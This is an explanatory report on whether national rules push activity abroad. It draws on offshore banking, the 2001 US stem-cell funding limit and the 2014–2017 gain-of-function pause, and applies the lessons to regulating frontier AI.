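Between the end of 1974 and September 1981, the foreign dollar assets of American banks' branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama grew from $31.5 billion to $152.7 billion. The number of bankers there hardly changed, so the asset figures alone would exaggerate how much of the industry moved to the Caribbean.

Regulators kept some control because the staff and head offices stayed in the United States. When a bank borrowed from its own Caribbean branch, the money came back onto its domestic books, where the Federal Reserve could impose a reserve requirement and did for much of this period. The Federal Reserve had much less control over an offshore branch that took deposits from foreigners and lent to other foreigners.

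Shadow banking is lending by firms that are not legally banks and that fund the loans with short-term borrowing. It lets business move outside bank regulation without leaving the country. Suppose a rule requires a bank to fund $8 of every $100 in loans with its shareholders' money, known as capital. The bank can set up a separate company that buys the loans and pays for them by selling short-term debt to investors. The loans then leave the bank's balance sheet, and the bank may no longer need the $8 of capital. If the bank also promises to lend to the company whenever investors stop buying its debt, the bank still carries much of the risk.

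Banks set up many companies like this before the 2008 crisis. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) mentions them as another form of regulatory arbitrage, which let banks take on more debt relative to their capital. The lending stayed in the country, so it doesn't count as leakage, but a government has to notice the new companies before it can extend the rule to them.

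### How strongly lending responds to rules

Houston and colleagues were mainly interested in lending across borders. They used data on the foreign claims (loans and other assets) of banks from 26 countries in 120 recipient countries between 1996 and 2007. Three worldwide surveys supplied scores for the strictness of each country's banking rules. In simplified form, they estimated

F_srt = a × R_st + b × R_rt + controls + e

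F is the percentage growth in year t of claims that banks from source country s hold in recipient country r. R is the strictness of the rules in each country, and e is the error term. The controls include distance, language, income, legal institutions, and constants for each country and year. If banks shift their lending to escape rules, a should be positive and b negative.

With other factors held constant, bank claims on the least restrictive recipient country grew an estimated 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the most restrictive one, a substantial difference when average growth was 2.9%. A one-standard-deviation rise in the strictness of a country's capital rules increased the growth of lending out of that country by about 1 percentage point and reduced the growth of lending into it by about 0.8 points.

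Houston and colleagues found that differences in regulation had much stronger effects on lending to developed countries, and to countries with strong property rights, strong creditor protection and good sharing of credit information, than on lending elsewhere. In a separate estimate, a one-standard-deviation improvement in creditor rights raised the annual growth of total inflows by 6 percentage points. Lenders care more about being repaid than about light rules. A country hoping to attract AI research might similarly need courts that protect investors, as well as permissive laws.

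The study has an important weakness, however. Its data show which country's banks made a loan and where the borrower was, but not which office made the loan. If a bank in a strict country lends directly from its head office, that country's rules still apply.

Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Loan Location Decisions by Multinational Banks*, examined 214,230 contributions to syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, by 42 international banking groups from 1999 to 2014. For each contribution, they compared the country of the office the bank lent from with the other countries where it could have made the loan. If a country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, the odds that a bank would choose it were about 21% lower.

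Yet banks made few loans this way. At the peak in 2000, about 8% of cross-border syndicated lending went through a subsidiary in a country with laxer capital rules than the parent bank's home country. Capital rules also had a stronger effect on which country a bank lent from when the borrower had a credit rating, and a weaker effect when borrower and lender came from very different cultures. Banks were apparently more willing to give up local knowledge when they could judge a borrower from a distance.

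Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, asked whether such behaviour does harm. In 916 cross-border takeovers between 1995 and 2012, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those of the target banks' countries. The target banks' share prices, and the combined value of buyer and target, rose more when the buyer's country had stricter rules than the target's. They therefore favour a benign reading, in which banks escape costly rules to pursue good investments and the target may gain from the stricter supervision its new owner faces.

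Share prices can't show whether relocation is benign, because shareholders may also profit from risks that taxpayers would have to cover in a crisis. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that banking groups with a larger share of relocated loans tended to be riskier and to contribute more to risk in the financial system. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that relocation is benign. Still, an owner may bring stricter standards along. An American AI laboratory working abroad might be more careful than a local rival, so its relocation could be less dangerous than an expansion of the same size by the rival.

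Banking also provides evidence about rivals. Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2016), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Action*, studied what foreign banks did after 38 countries changed their banking rules between 2005 and 2013. They compared capital requirements with lending standards, such as limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the house's value. Local branches of foreign banks follow their home countries' capital requirements rather than the local ones, but a country's lending standards usually apply to every loan made there.

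After a country tightened capital requirements, the quarterly growth of foreign banks' lending to its households and firms rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Tighter lending standards had no significant effect. The estimates also imply a rise of about 3.3 points where foreign banks operated only through branches, which are exempt from local capital rules, and roughly none where they operated only through subsidiaries, which have to follow those rules.

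These figures measure how much foreign banks' lending grew, not what share of the suppressed lending it replaced. If foreign banks supplied a fifth of a country's credit, an extra 1.3% in their lending would add only about 0.26% to the total. Credit also shifted towards non-banks, especially in advanced economies, according to research by Cizel, Frost, Houben and Wierts that Reinhardt and Sowerbutts cite.

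### Common standards and access to the dollar

Regulators can reduce the gain from moving by agreeing on a common minimum. In its first capital accord, in 1988, the Basel Committee, a forum of national bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The committee later revised the standards, most heavily in the Basel III accord after the 2008 crisis. National authorities still had to write the standards into law and enforce them. Karolyi and Taboada report that in 2011 José María Roldán, a committee member, warned that banking would go "to the country that has a softer approach" if countries applied Basel III unevenly.

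The first accord did not end arbitrage or stop banks from moving loans into shadow banking. Houston and colleagues found arbitrage in data that start eight years after the accord. The record improved after the crisis. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that lax capital rules attracted loans from 1999 to 2006 but not from 2007 to 2014, even though the gap between strict and lax countries had not narrowed significantly.

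They attribute the change partly to banks' larger capital reserves, which left them less to gain from a lenient location. Home countries had also hired more supervisors, and the average number rose by 43%. With enough staff, a home regulator can apply capital rules to a whole banking group, including its foreign subsidiaries' loans. Moving a loan to a lax country then saves the group little or no capital. By 2016, all ten home countries in the study had group-wide capital rules, up from five of nine in 2012.

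The evidence on capital is firmer than the evidence on supervisors, whose effect lost significance in some versions of the analysis. An earlier draft of the work, *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border syndicated loans* (Demirgüç-Kunt, Horváth and Huizinga, 2019), raises another possibility, that subsidiaries in lax countries could no longer lend as they had before the crisis.

A state can also act alone if foreign firms need something it controls. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 (FATCA) requires foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it, including interest and dividends. Few international banks can afford to lose that much, and more than 100 governments have made agreements with the United States to implement the law.

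FATCA changed what banks do far outside the United States. It has only partly remedied tax evasion, because some banks responded by turning American customers away and the law does not cover everything an American can own abroad, such as a house held directly. Its power over foreign banks comes from the dollar system. Even Eurodollar banks, which avoided American reserve requirements, settled payments through balances at banks in the United States.

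### What frontier AI shares with banking

Money moves easily because deposits and loans are legal claims. To move one, a bank only has to change which office owes or is owed the money, and therefore which country's law applies. A dollar booked in Nassau buys as much as one booked in New York, so q, the relative productivity of relocated work, is close to 1.

Frontier AI companies can use some of the same methods. They can spread contracts and rented computing power across several countries, like the Bermuda company in Nussbaum's example. Some start-ups have reincorporated in Singapore.

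A subsidiary would not help a laboratory the way a brass-plate branch helped a bank. If a company assigned a forbidden training run to a subsidiary in the Caymans while its researchers and chips stayed in California, the run would still take place in California. Like the lending standards that Reinhardt and Sowerbutts studied, a ban on the activity itself would cover everyone doing the work there, whichever company's name was on the contract. A rule that applied only to companies incorporated in the United States would be much easier to avoid.

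Remote access is harder to address because researchers in California could direct a training run in a foreign data centre, much as bankers in New York ran the business of a Caribbean branch. A rule limited to domestic data centres would not apply to that run, but one that also covered the people directing it could apply to the researchers in California. Their company would still need a foreign data centre with enough suitable chips and electricity, and export controls could make those chips harder to obtain.

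Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, come closest to money in how easily they move abroad. A company can copy them to another country in hours, but the recipient still needs enough compute to run the model, and usually far more to train its successor.

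## Did US stem-cell research move abroad after 2001?

In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and several other countries were encouraging it. Many American biologists expected an exodus, even though scientists are harder to move than bank deposits because their work depends on a laboratory, trained staff and colleagues nearby. Researchers have since counted papers in the field, tracked individual scientists' moves between cities, and asked other scientists where they wanted to work.

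### What the policy restricted

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about a week old and can develop into nearly any tissue in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists grow the cells from one embryo into a "line", a population that keeps dividing and that they can share with other laboratories. Deriving a line normally destroys the embryo, which is why the research is controversial.

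From 1996, Congress barred the federal health department from funding research that destroys embryos, so a biotechnology company, Geron, paid for Thomson's work. In August 2000 the Clinton administration decided that federal grants could support research on stem-cell lines that others had derived with private money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, invited applications but had awarded no grants by April 2001, when the Bush administration suspended the plan.

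On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that federal grants could support research only on human embryonic stem-cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counted more than 60 such lines and stated that the decision applied only to federal funds. Scientists could still derive and study new lines with money from companies, donors or state governments. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) reports that the main practical burden fell on scientists who also held federal grants, because they had to keep their federally funded work and their work on new lines in separate laboratories.

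The existing lines were a poor substitute for new ones. Levine (2006) reports in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* that five years later the NIH had approved only 21 lines. Scientists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. The limit lasted until March 2009.

The policy provided less money than Clinton's plan would have, but more than scientists had actually received before, because the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells didn't reach laboratories until 2002.

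### Roger Pedersen's departure

Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, applied for a federal grant as soon as the Clinton administration allowed it. The NIH phoned on 12 April 2001 to say it had suspended his application, according to Manier's *A refreshing change of climate* (2007). He had an offer from the University of Cambridge at the time. *US fears brain drain to UK* (Times Higher Education, 2001) reported that he also had to suspend privately funded work that month on deriving new stem-cell lines on his campus. Britain's Medical Research Council arranged an accelerated grant, and in mid-July he announced that he was leaving.

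Bush's speech was still more than three weeks away, so Pedersen left because of uncertainty about federal support rather than the policy that people later blamed. But his case shaped what they expected the policy to do. When Bush announced the limit, the Stanford scientist Ben Barres predicted a "brain drain", according to California Healthline's *Scientists ‘Divided’ Over Bush Decision*.

A year later, Times Higher Education's *Stem-cell exile raises hopes* (2002) found that there had been no rush to Britain. In 2007 Pedersen told Manier that the flow of American recruits to his centre was a "brain trickle". He often competed for them with Harvard and the Californian universities, and few Americans could have afforded to copy him, since he had taken a pay cut of about half. He also lost time by moving. A year after he arrived in Cambridge, with £1 million from the Medical Research Council,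 he had not yet published a British paper.

Pedersen suspected that the field was also losing people whom a count of scientists moving abroad would miss. Many young researchers told him they had chosen a less controversial field because the future of stem-cell research looked so uncertain. If that was common, the policy reduced the research without moving it abroad.

### Did American output fall?

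Furman and colleagues found a large early fall in US stem-cell research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 papers an NIH report had treated as the foundation of the field. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for RNA interference (RNAi), a method of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but no government restricted RNAi.

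They then compared American with foreign follow-up work in both fields, before and after 2001. Suppose American and foreign scientists published equal numbers of papers in each field before 2001. If the numbers stayed equal in RNAi afterwards but Americans published only 60 stem-cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, the estimated effect would be a 40% fall in American stem-cell papers relative to foreign ones.

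On this measure, American output was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. The figures probably overstate how much American research the policy suppressed. They compare American output with foreign output, so the gap would also widen if foreign scientists published more. The 2001 drop also came too early for the policy to explain much of it, because the speech was in August and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the presidential election of November 2000, but even the election came late to affect papers published in the first months of 2001.

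The recovery depended on finding other money or partners. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. The number of papers written only by Americans fell the most, while the number with both American and foreign authors was unaffected after 2001.

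*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It compared the authors' countries for 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells with those for other stem-cell research and RNAi. It classed 34 countries as permissive and ten as restrictive, and treated the United States separately.

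| Share of world papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1980–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 31% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| Restrictive countries | 11% | 27% | 28% | 25% |

The United States produced at least as large a share of embryonic stem-cell papers as it did of papers in the other two fields. American output could still have fallen steeply in the early years. Scientists worldwide published only 42 of the embryonic stem-cell papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even halving American output in that period would barely change the total through 2010.

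The American share of embryonic stem-cell papers is also inflated because the restrictive countries published so few. Comparing the United States only with permissive countries avoids this problem. For every 100 embryonic stem-cell papers from permissive countries, the United States produced 63. The equivalent figures were 67 for other stem cells in the same years and 92 for RNAi. American output on embryonic stem cells was therefore slightly lower than expected based on other stem cells, and about a third lower than expected based on RNAi.

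Much therefore depends on whether RNAi is a fair comparison. In *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012) doubt that it is, because RNAi needs only common laboratory techniques, while embryonic stem cells are scarce, hard to grow and handled by specially trained staff. Among papers that reported new experiments with the cells, they found that American groups published 41.2% in 2002–06 and 41.6% in 2007–11. In 2003, when Furman and colleagues' measure was at its lowest, American groups published 14 of the world's 31 such papers.

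Many papers that cite a discovery do not use it in an experiment, so the two methods measure different things. The evidence that American follow-up work fell temporarily is reasonably good, but the size of the fall is uncertain. There is little sign of lasting damage to the American share.

### Deriving new lines

Totals could still hide an effect on the work Bush most wanted to discourage. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, Moon and Cho (2014) sorted 993 papers by whether they concerned deriving new cell lines, turning stem cells into specialised types, or medical uses.

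The American share of derivation papers fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 13.9% in 2002–05, then rose to 27.3% in 2006–08, while the limit was still in force. Over the same periods, the American share of papers on specialised cell types rose from 25% to 31.6% and then 33%. The fall in derivation is consistent with the policy having an effect, but American scientists contributed to only two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and 30 in the third, so a couple more or fewer papers would change the pattern.

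The policy made new lines less useful because scientists could no longer study them with federal money, so laboratories had less reason to derive them. Congress had already ruled out grants for derivation itself.

American scientists often worked on derivation with foreign partners. Of their 37 derivation papers between 1998 and 2008, 26 (70%) had foreign co-authors, compared with 23% of American RNAi papers. Vakili and colleagues looked at embryonic stem-cell research as a whole and found that, from 2002 to 2010, American scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones. In the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5.

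Such a partnership can move the restricted step abroad without anyone changing jobs. For example, a British laboratory can derive the stem-cell line while its American partner does the work that federal money can support. But not every joint paper is evidence that research moved abroad, since the foreign partner might have done the work anyway. Both of the American derivation papers from 1998–2001 had foreign co-authors, so the policy did not start these collaborations.

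There are also signs that rival countries expanded their research. China's and Britain's shares of derivation papers each rose by about 17 percentage points in 2002–05, again on small numbers, then fell back somewhat as the United States recovered. Vakili and colleagues cite Dominique McMahon's interviews in China, India and Brazil, where several people described the wider field of regenerative medicine as strategic to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem-cell research.

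### Where the scientists went

Publication counts cannot show whether scientists emigrated. A 2021 analysis measured this more directly, using the addresses on scientists' papers in MEDLINE, a database of medical and biological research. It counted a scientist as having moved if the city on their papers in the two years before a given year differed from the city in the two years after.

The analysis counted people as human embryonic stem-cell researchers if one of their papers mentioned both stem cells and human embryos in its title or abstract. Its control groups were scientists who worked on other stem cells and life scientists with no link to the field. Among those who moved to another city between 1998 and 2008, it estimated the probability that they went abroad, adjusting for their age, productivity, home state and the year.

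Until 2002, human embryonic stem-cell researchers who moved were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. That likelihood jumped in 2003, quickly fell back, and was lower than the other life scientists' after 2005. The timing of the jump is consistent with a response to the 2001 policy, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Few stem-cell researchers moved in any one year, so the analysis could easily miss a small effect, though it would be much less likely to miss a mass departure.

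The clearer movement was towards California. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which committed the state to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years, or about $300 million a year. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. According to Vaughan (2012), Pedersen's departure had become part of the argument for such funding.

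Lawsuits delayed the first grants from California's new stem-cell institute, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006, but scientists responded before then. Among human embryonic stem-cell researchers who moved from elsewhere, the estimated probability of choosing California rose from about 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then returned to the 7% typical of life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, which suggests that some scientists who might have emigrated went to California instead.

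American output began to recover in 2004, but no state awarded grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, so Proposition 71 cannot explain the early recovery. Donors and foreign partners are likelier explanations. State money mattered more later. Vakili and colleagues found that publication trends in states with and without state funding were similar until about 2007. Output then rose sharply in the five states that had begun funding in 2005 or 2006, and declined in states that never offered any. California accounted for 30% of American papers and Massachusetts for 12%, but both were already strong in biology, so state funding probably explains only part of their share.

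Levine's surveys help explain why so many scientists looked to other states. In late 2005 he surveyed 365 stem-cell scientists at American institutions, and soon afterwards 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. Among laboratory heads, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the other researchers. Working in a state with restrictive laws raised stem-cell scientists' stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

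*State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* (2012) found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where stem-cell scientists wanted to be. Of the scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, 89% put California among the three states where they would most like to do that work. Other countries were less attractive. When junior scientists were asked where they would go if they moved, 21% of those in stem cells named another country, compared with 7% in other fields. Levine attributes the difference largely to the number of foreigners in stem-cell research.

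These answers describe intentions, and only 35% of the stem-cell scientists Levine contacted gave usable ones. Scientists who were considering a move may have been more likely to reply. When laboratory heads chose the most important factor in a move, 37% picked a strong network of collaborators and 15% picked state funding for stem-cell research. The concentration of researchers in California and Massachusetts therefore made those states more attractive than most foreign havens.

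### Countries with stricter laws

Few scientists left the United States, partly because they could lawfully continue at home with non-federal money or share the work with foreign partners. Scientists in the ten countries that Vakili and colleagues class as restrictive usually had fewer options. Italy and Austria did not allow researchers to derive new stem-cell lines or study existing ones. Germany allowed work on existing lines but banned deriving new ones.

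The restrictive countries published 11% of embryonic stem-cell papers, less than half their share of either comparison field. The American funding limit had no comparable effect. Counting Japan as restrictive is debatable, since Furman and colleagues and Moon and Cho both treat it as permissive. Without Japan, though, the restrictive countries' share would still be about 7%, compared with roughly 19% of other stem-cell papers in the same years and 15% of RNAi papers.

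The laws may not fully explain this gap. Vakili and colleagues counted some countries as restrictive partly because of their cultural norms, and fewer scientists may choose a kind of research that the public dislikes, even if it is legal. Restrictive laws also did not stop the field from growing in Germany, where Löser and colleagues found that output increased between 2007 and 2011.

The permissive countries' high share does not prove that they took over the missing work. Shares add up to 100%, so if one group publishes less, the others' shares rise even if they publish nothing extra. Suppose that, without any restrictions, every 100 embryonic stem-cell papers would have been split as other stem-cell papers were in the same years: 29 from the United States, 43 from permissive countries and 28 from restrictive ones. If restrictive countries' laws cut their 28 papers to 9 and nobody else made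 up the difference, 81 papers would be left. The United States would have 36% of them, permissive countries 53% and restrictive countries 11%, close to the actual shares of 34%, 54% and 11%.

On that baseline, the figures are consistent with no leakage. With RNAi as the baseline, the same calculation gives permissive countries an expected share of about 44%, ten points below their actual share, so rivals could have expanded substantially. The data are not enough to determine which baseline is right.

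A national ban on some kind of AI research would resemble the German or Italian laws more than Bush's policy. Harvard's donors and California's voters could keep American stem-cell scientists working only because his policy left the research legal.

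## Did the 2014–2017 pause move risky virus research abroad?

In October 2014 the US government stopped issuing new funds for certain experiments that could make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Like Bush's stem-cell policy, the pause limited federal money and left the research legal. After COVID-19 emerged in Wuhan in late 2019, some people claimed that the pause had driven such work to China. The evidence is thinner than for stem cells and consists mostly of emails, grant records and testimony.

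Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability or improves an existing one. Much of it is routine, such as engineering viruses to attack cancer cells. The dispute is over a small number of experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier or help it spread. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses are close to causing a pandemic, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. Scientists disagree about which experiments the term covers. "No one agrees on what it is," the biosecurity specialist Nicholas Evans says in *Gain-of-function research* (Schmidt, 2021).

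### What the pause stopped

The controversy began when two teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both had NIH support, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. The outcry led to a year-long moratorium on research with that type of flu. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that in 2014, as many as 75 scientists at a federal agency were exposed to anthrax, and staff at another found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage.

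On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) announced a pause covering influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. Federal agencies could not give new funding to projects that might reasonably be expected to make these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. The government also encouraged scientists without federal funding to pause such work. It planned to have a new policy within a year.

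Work under existing federal contracts stopped, but the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants, according to a FAQ the U.S. Government (2014) published in November. By then, NIH had identified 18 projects that might be affected. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, NIH director Francis Collins put the number at 21 when the pause ended and said 10 had later received exemptions, which leaves 11 without one.

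The policy took three years instead of one. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, when the federal health department adopted a review framework called P3CO. The framework covered proposals to make any pathogen with pandemic potential more transmissible or more deadly. Before NIH could fund such a project, a departmental panel had to consider whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Collins did not consider this a significant change. By 2021, according to the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, public records showed reviews of only two projects, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

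### The case that work moved to Wuhan

During the pause, NIH money reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York. In September 2015, eleven months after the pause began, scientists in Wuhan built hybrids of different bat coronaviruses as part of the NIH-funded project. Taken alone, these facts make it plausible that NIH sent abroad research it could no longer fund at home.

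But the Wuhan institute was already studying bat coronaviruses before the pause. *Written Testimony of Richard H. Ebright* (2024) dates its searches for new ones to 2013 and its gain-of-function work to 2015. The American grant also seems to have started before the pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that EcoHealth's second annual progress report was due in spring 2016, which implies that the five-year grant began around mid-2014. The pause therefore did not create the partnership, although it could still have influenced which experiments the partners chose later.

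The sums were small. An NIH official wrote in 2016 that the Wuhan institute would receive about $160,000 in each of the grant's last three years, or $480,000 in all. Showing displacement would require evidence that this money, or the experiments it paid for, would otherwise have gone to an American laboratory. Ebright, who is among the harshest critics of the research, complains that NIH failed to apply the pause in Wuhan, but he does not claim displacement.

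He also believes that COVID-19 came from a laboratory there. The origin of the virus remains unsettled, but the displacement claim does not depend on it. Even proof of a laboratory accident in Wuhan would not show that an American funding rule had caused the research to be done there.

### Did the pause cover the Wuhan experiments?

NIH officials considered this question in 2016, and U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, later obtained their emails through a lawsuit. In May, EcoHealth reported the two hybrids its partners had already built, and proposed to test them and make more. NIH staff asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied that the hybrids were only "SARS-like", so researchers believed the pause did not cover them. An NIH scientist on the committee that reviewed the proposal agreed that this part was "technically not covered". She saw more potential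 for gain of function in a proposed set of MERS-like hybrids, but thought EcoHealth had adequate plans to stop if they became more dangerous. None of her colleagues objected, and NIH approved the experiments in July.

Ebright told the Senate that the work met the pause's definition. He told Schmidt he thinks the policy was meant to cover whole groups of related viruses, which would include the bat virus that the Wuhan scientists used as their base. NIH's infectious-disease institute told Schmidt that, apart from influenza, the pause covered only MERS and the specific virus that causes SARS. The 2014 announcement referred to "SARS viruses" without defining the term, so either reading is possible.

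The two sides also disagree about whether the experiments enhanced anything. The original bat virus could already infect human cells in a dish, so a hybrid that did the same had gained nothing in that respect. But in mice, three hybrids produced 10,000 times as much virus in the lungs as the original did. This result suggests that officials were too confident in 2016, but it doesn't prove that they misread the rule, because whether the pause applied depended on what scientists could reasonably expect beforehand. EcoHealth denies that it ever conducted gain-of-function research.

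Neither reading supports the claim that the pause pushed this work to China. If NIH's institute is right, the agency could have funded the same experiments in North Carolina, so the pause gave nobody a reason to do them in Wuhan. If Ebright is right, the pause applied to American-funded work in Wuhan as well as in the United States, and the work continued because officials did not enforce the pause.

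It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that Wuhan was a haven in practice because officials may have checked a distant laboratory less carefully than an American one. The emails offer some support for this. The reviewers relied partly on the institute's international reputation, and they dropped a question about whether its high-containment laboratory needed separate approval. But NIH was flexible at home too, exempting almost half of the paused projects. Showing that Wuhan got easier treatment would require comparing its case with how NIH handled a similar American proposal.

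### Did any project or scientist move?

Neither Ebright's testimony nor the press accounts of the pause mention a stopped project, or its lead scientist, moving abroad. Kawaoka was still in Wisconsin when the pause ended. According to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, he planned to propose experiments that his team had been unable to do during the pause. Waiting made sense because officials kept a one-year target for the pause and granted exemptions, and moving a high-containment laboratory could easily have taken longer than that.

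One exchange in the emails is weak evidence that work moved abroad. EcoHealth's letter to NIH named a biosafety committee at the University of North Carolina, a partner in related research, to oversee the experiments. When NIH asked where the work would take place, Daszak called this a clerical error and said that the Wuhan institute's own committee was responsible. The letter could mean that someone had once planned to do the work in North Carolina. But the Wuhan scientists had built their first hybrids nine months earlier, and Ebright describes the two institutions as still working together in November 2015.

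Fouchier's team was doing contested flu experiments in Rotterdam years before the pause, so its later work there would not count as relocation. The pause, an American funding rule, held back some of the team's research in the Netherlands, which is the opposite of leakage. Fouchier told Scientific American that he hoped to resubmit proposals for bird flu studies that had been approved before the pause and then put on hold.

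China also had its own capacity for this research. In 2013 Hualan Chen's team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, a state laboratory, reported in *Science* that it had made hybrid flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. The pause in American grants would not have stopped work that China paid for. If the Harbin team did more of this work after 2014, it might have been trying to get ahead while Americans waited, but it might equally have been responding to H7N9, a new bird flu that began infecting people in China in 2013.

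The evidence therefore suggests that relocation was close to zero, but the extent of rival expansion is unknown. Even a small amount of leakage could have mattered if the work abroad was more dangerous. Ebright testified that Wuhan scientists routinely handled SARS-related viruses at biosafety level 2, protected only by gloves and a lab coat. According to U.S. Right to Know, American guidelines generally treat that level as too low for such work. The relative danger of each unit of research abroad, w in the leakage formula, could have been well above 1.

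### What can a funder control abroad?

When NIH approved the Wuhan experiments in July 2016, it required the scientists to stop all experiments with any hybrid that grew more than ten times as much as the virus it was based on, and to notify both NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The hybrids that produced 10,000 times as much virus exceeded that limit a thousandfold. Ebright testified that the researchers neither stopped nor notified NIH immediately. He also faults NIH for renewing the grant after it received the lung results in a March 2018 progress report.

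NIH asked for the institute's original laboratory records in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but the institute did not respond. NIH ended its funding in August 2022, and the government barred the institute from federal contracts and grants in 2023. The health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and later barred the organisation from federal money for at least five years.

A funder can set conditions, demand reports and stop paying, but it usually has no power to enter a foreign laboratory or seize its notebooks. It therefore depends on the grantee to report honestly and on its own staff to read the reports. Threatening to stop paying also has less effect on a laboratory that needs the money less. Withholding American funds paused experiments in Rotterdam, but the Wuhan institute received much less than a large laboratory costs to run and could presumably have continued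 without that money.

### Executive Order 14292

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 went further than the 2014 pause. It suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until the government wrote a new policy, and banned such funding in "countries of concern", including China. A month later, according to the University of Maine, NIH ordered an end to support for such projects there, even collaborations that involved no American money. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

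The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 20 July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment on any pathogen if the experiments could seriously harm society. An independent board must review borderline projects. The policy also bars federal funding for all life-science research in countries of concern, including work unrelated to dangerous viruses. Laboratories in other foreign countries that receive American money must meet American safety standards.

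Privately funded work remains legal, and the policy acknowledges that stopping it would require a new law. But an institution that takes any federal money for the life sciences must now look for dangerous gain-of-function research across all its laboratories and report each year on any that is funded from other sources. If it breaks the rules, it can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years, which is a much stronger threat to a university that depends on NIH than losing one grant.

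NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency issued detailed rules, which were due by 17 November, 120 days after the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the broad bans to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

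The ban on funding in China stops American money from paying for experiments like those in Wuhan. It also ends the reports and conditions that came with the money, however poorly they worked. The coronavirus researcher Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina had already told Undark that he worried restrictions could shift virology to countries with looser rules. The 2014 pause provides little evidence for or against his prediction, because a temporary pause with exemptions gives scientists much less reason to leave than a ban with no end date.

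### What would measure displacement?

The official notices, Ebright's testimony and the press accounts of the pause contain no estimate of how much research moved abroad. Undark cites a 2023 review that found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of published gain-of-function studies. That figure covers the whole field, including routine work, and a single share can't show whether research moved after 2014.

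A proper estimate would start with the 21 paused projects, the dates of the ten exemptions, and where each team worked afterwards. To see whether foreign rivals expanded, researchers could compare foreign papers on the restricted experiments with foreign papers on similar work the pause did not cover, such as studies of natural flu strains, before and after October 2014. They would also need foreign laboratories' funding records, because a paper from Rotterdam might depend on an American grant.

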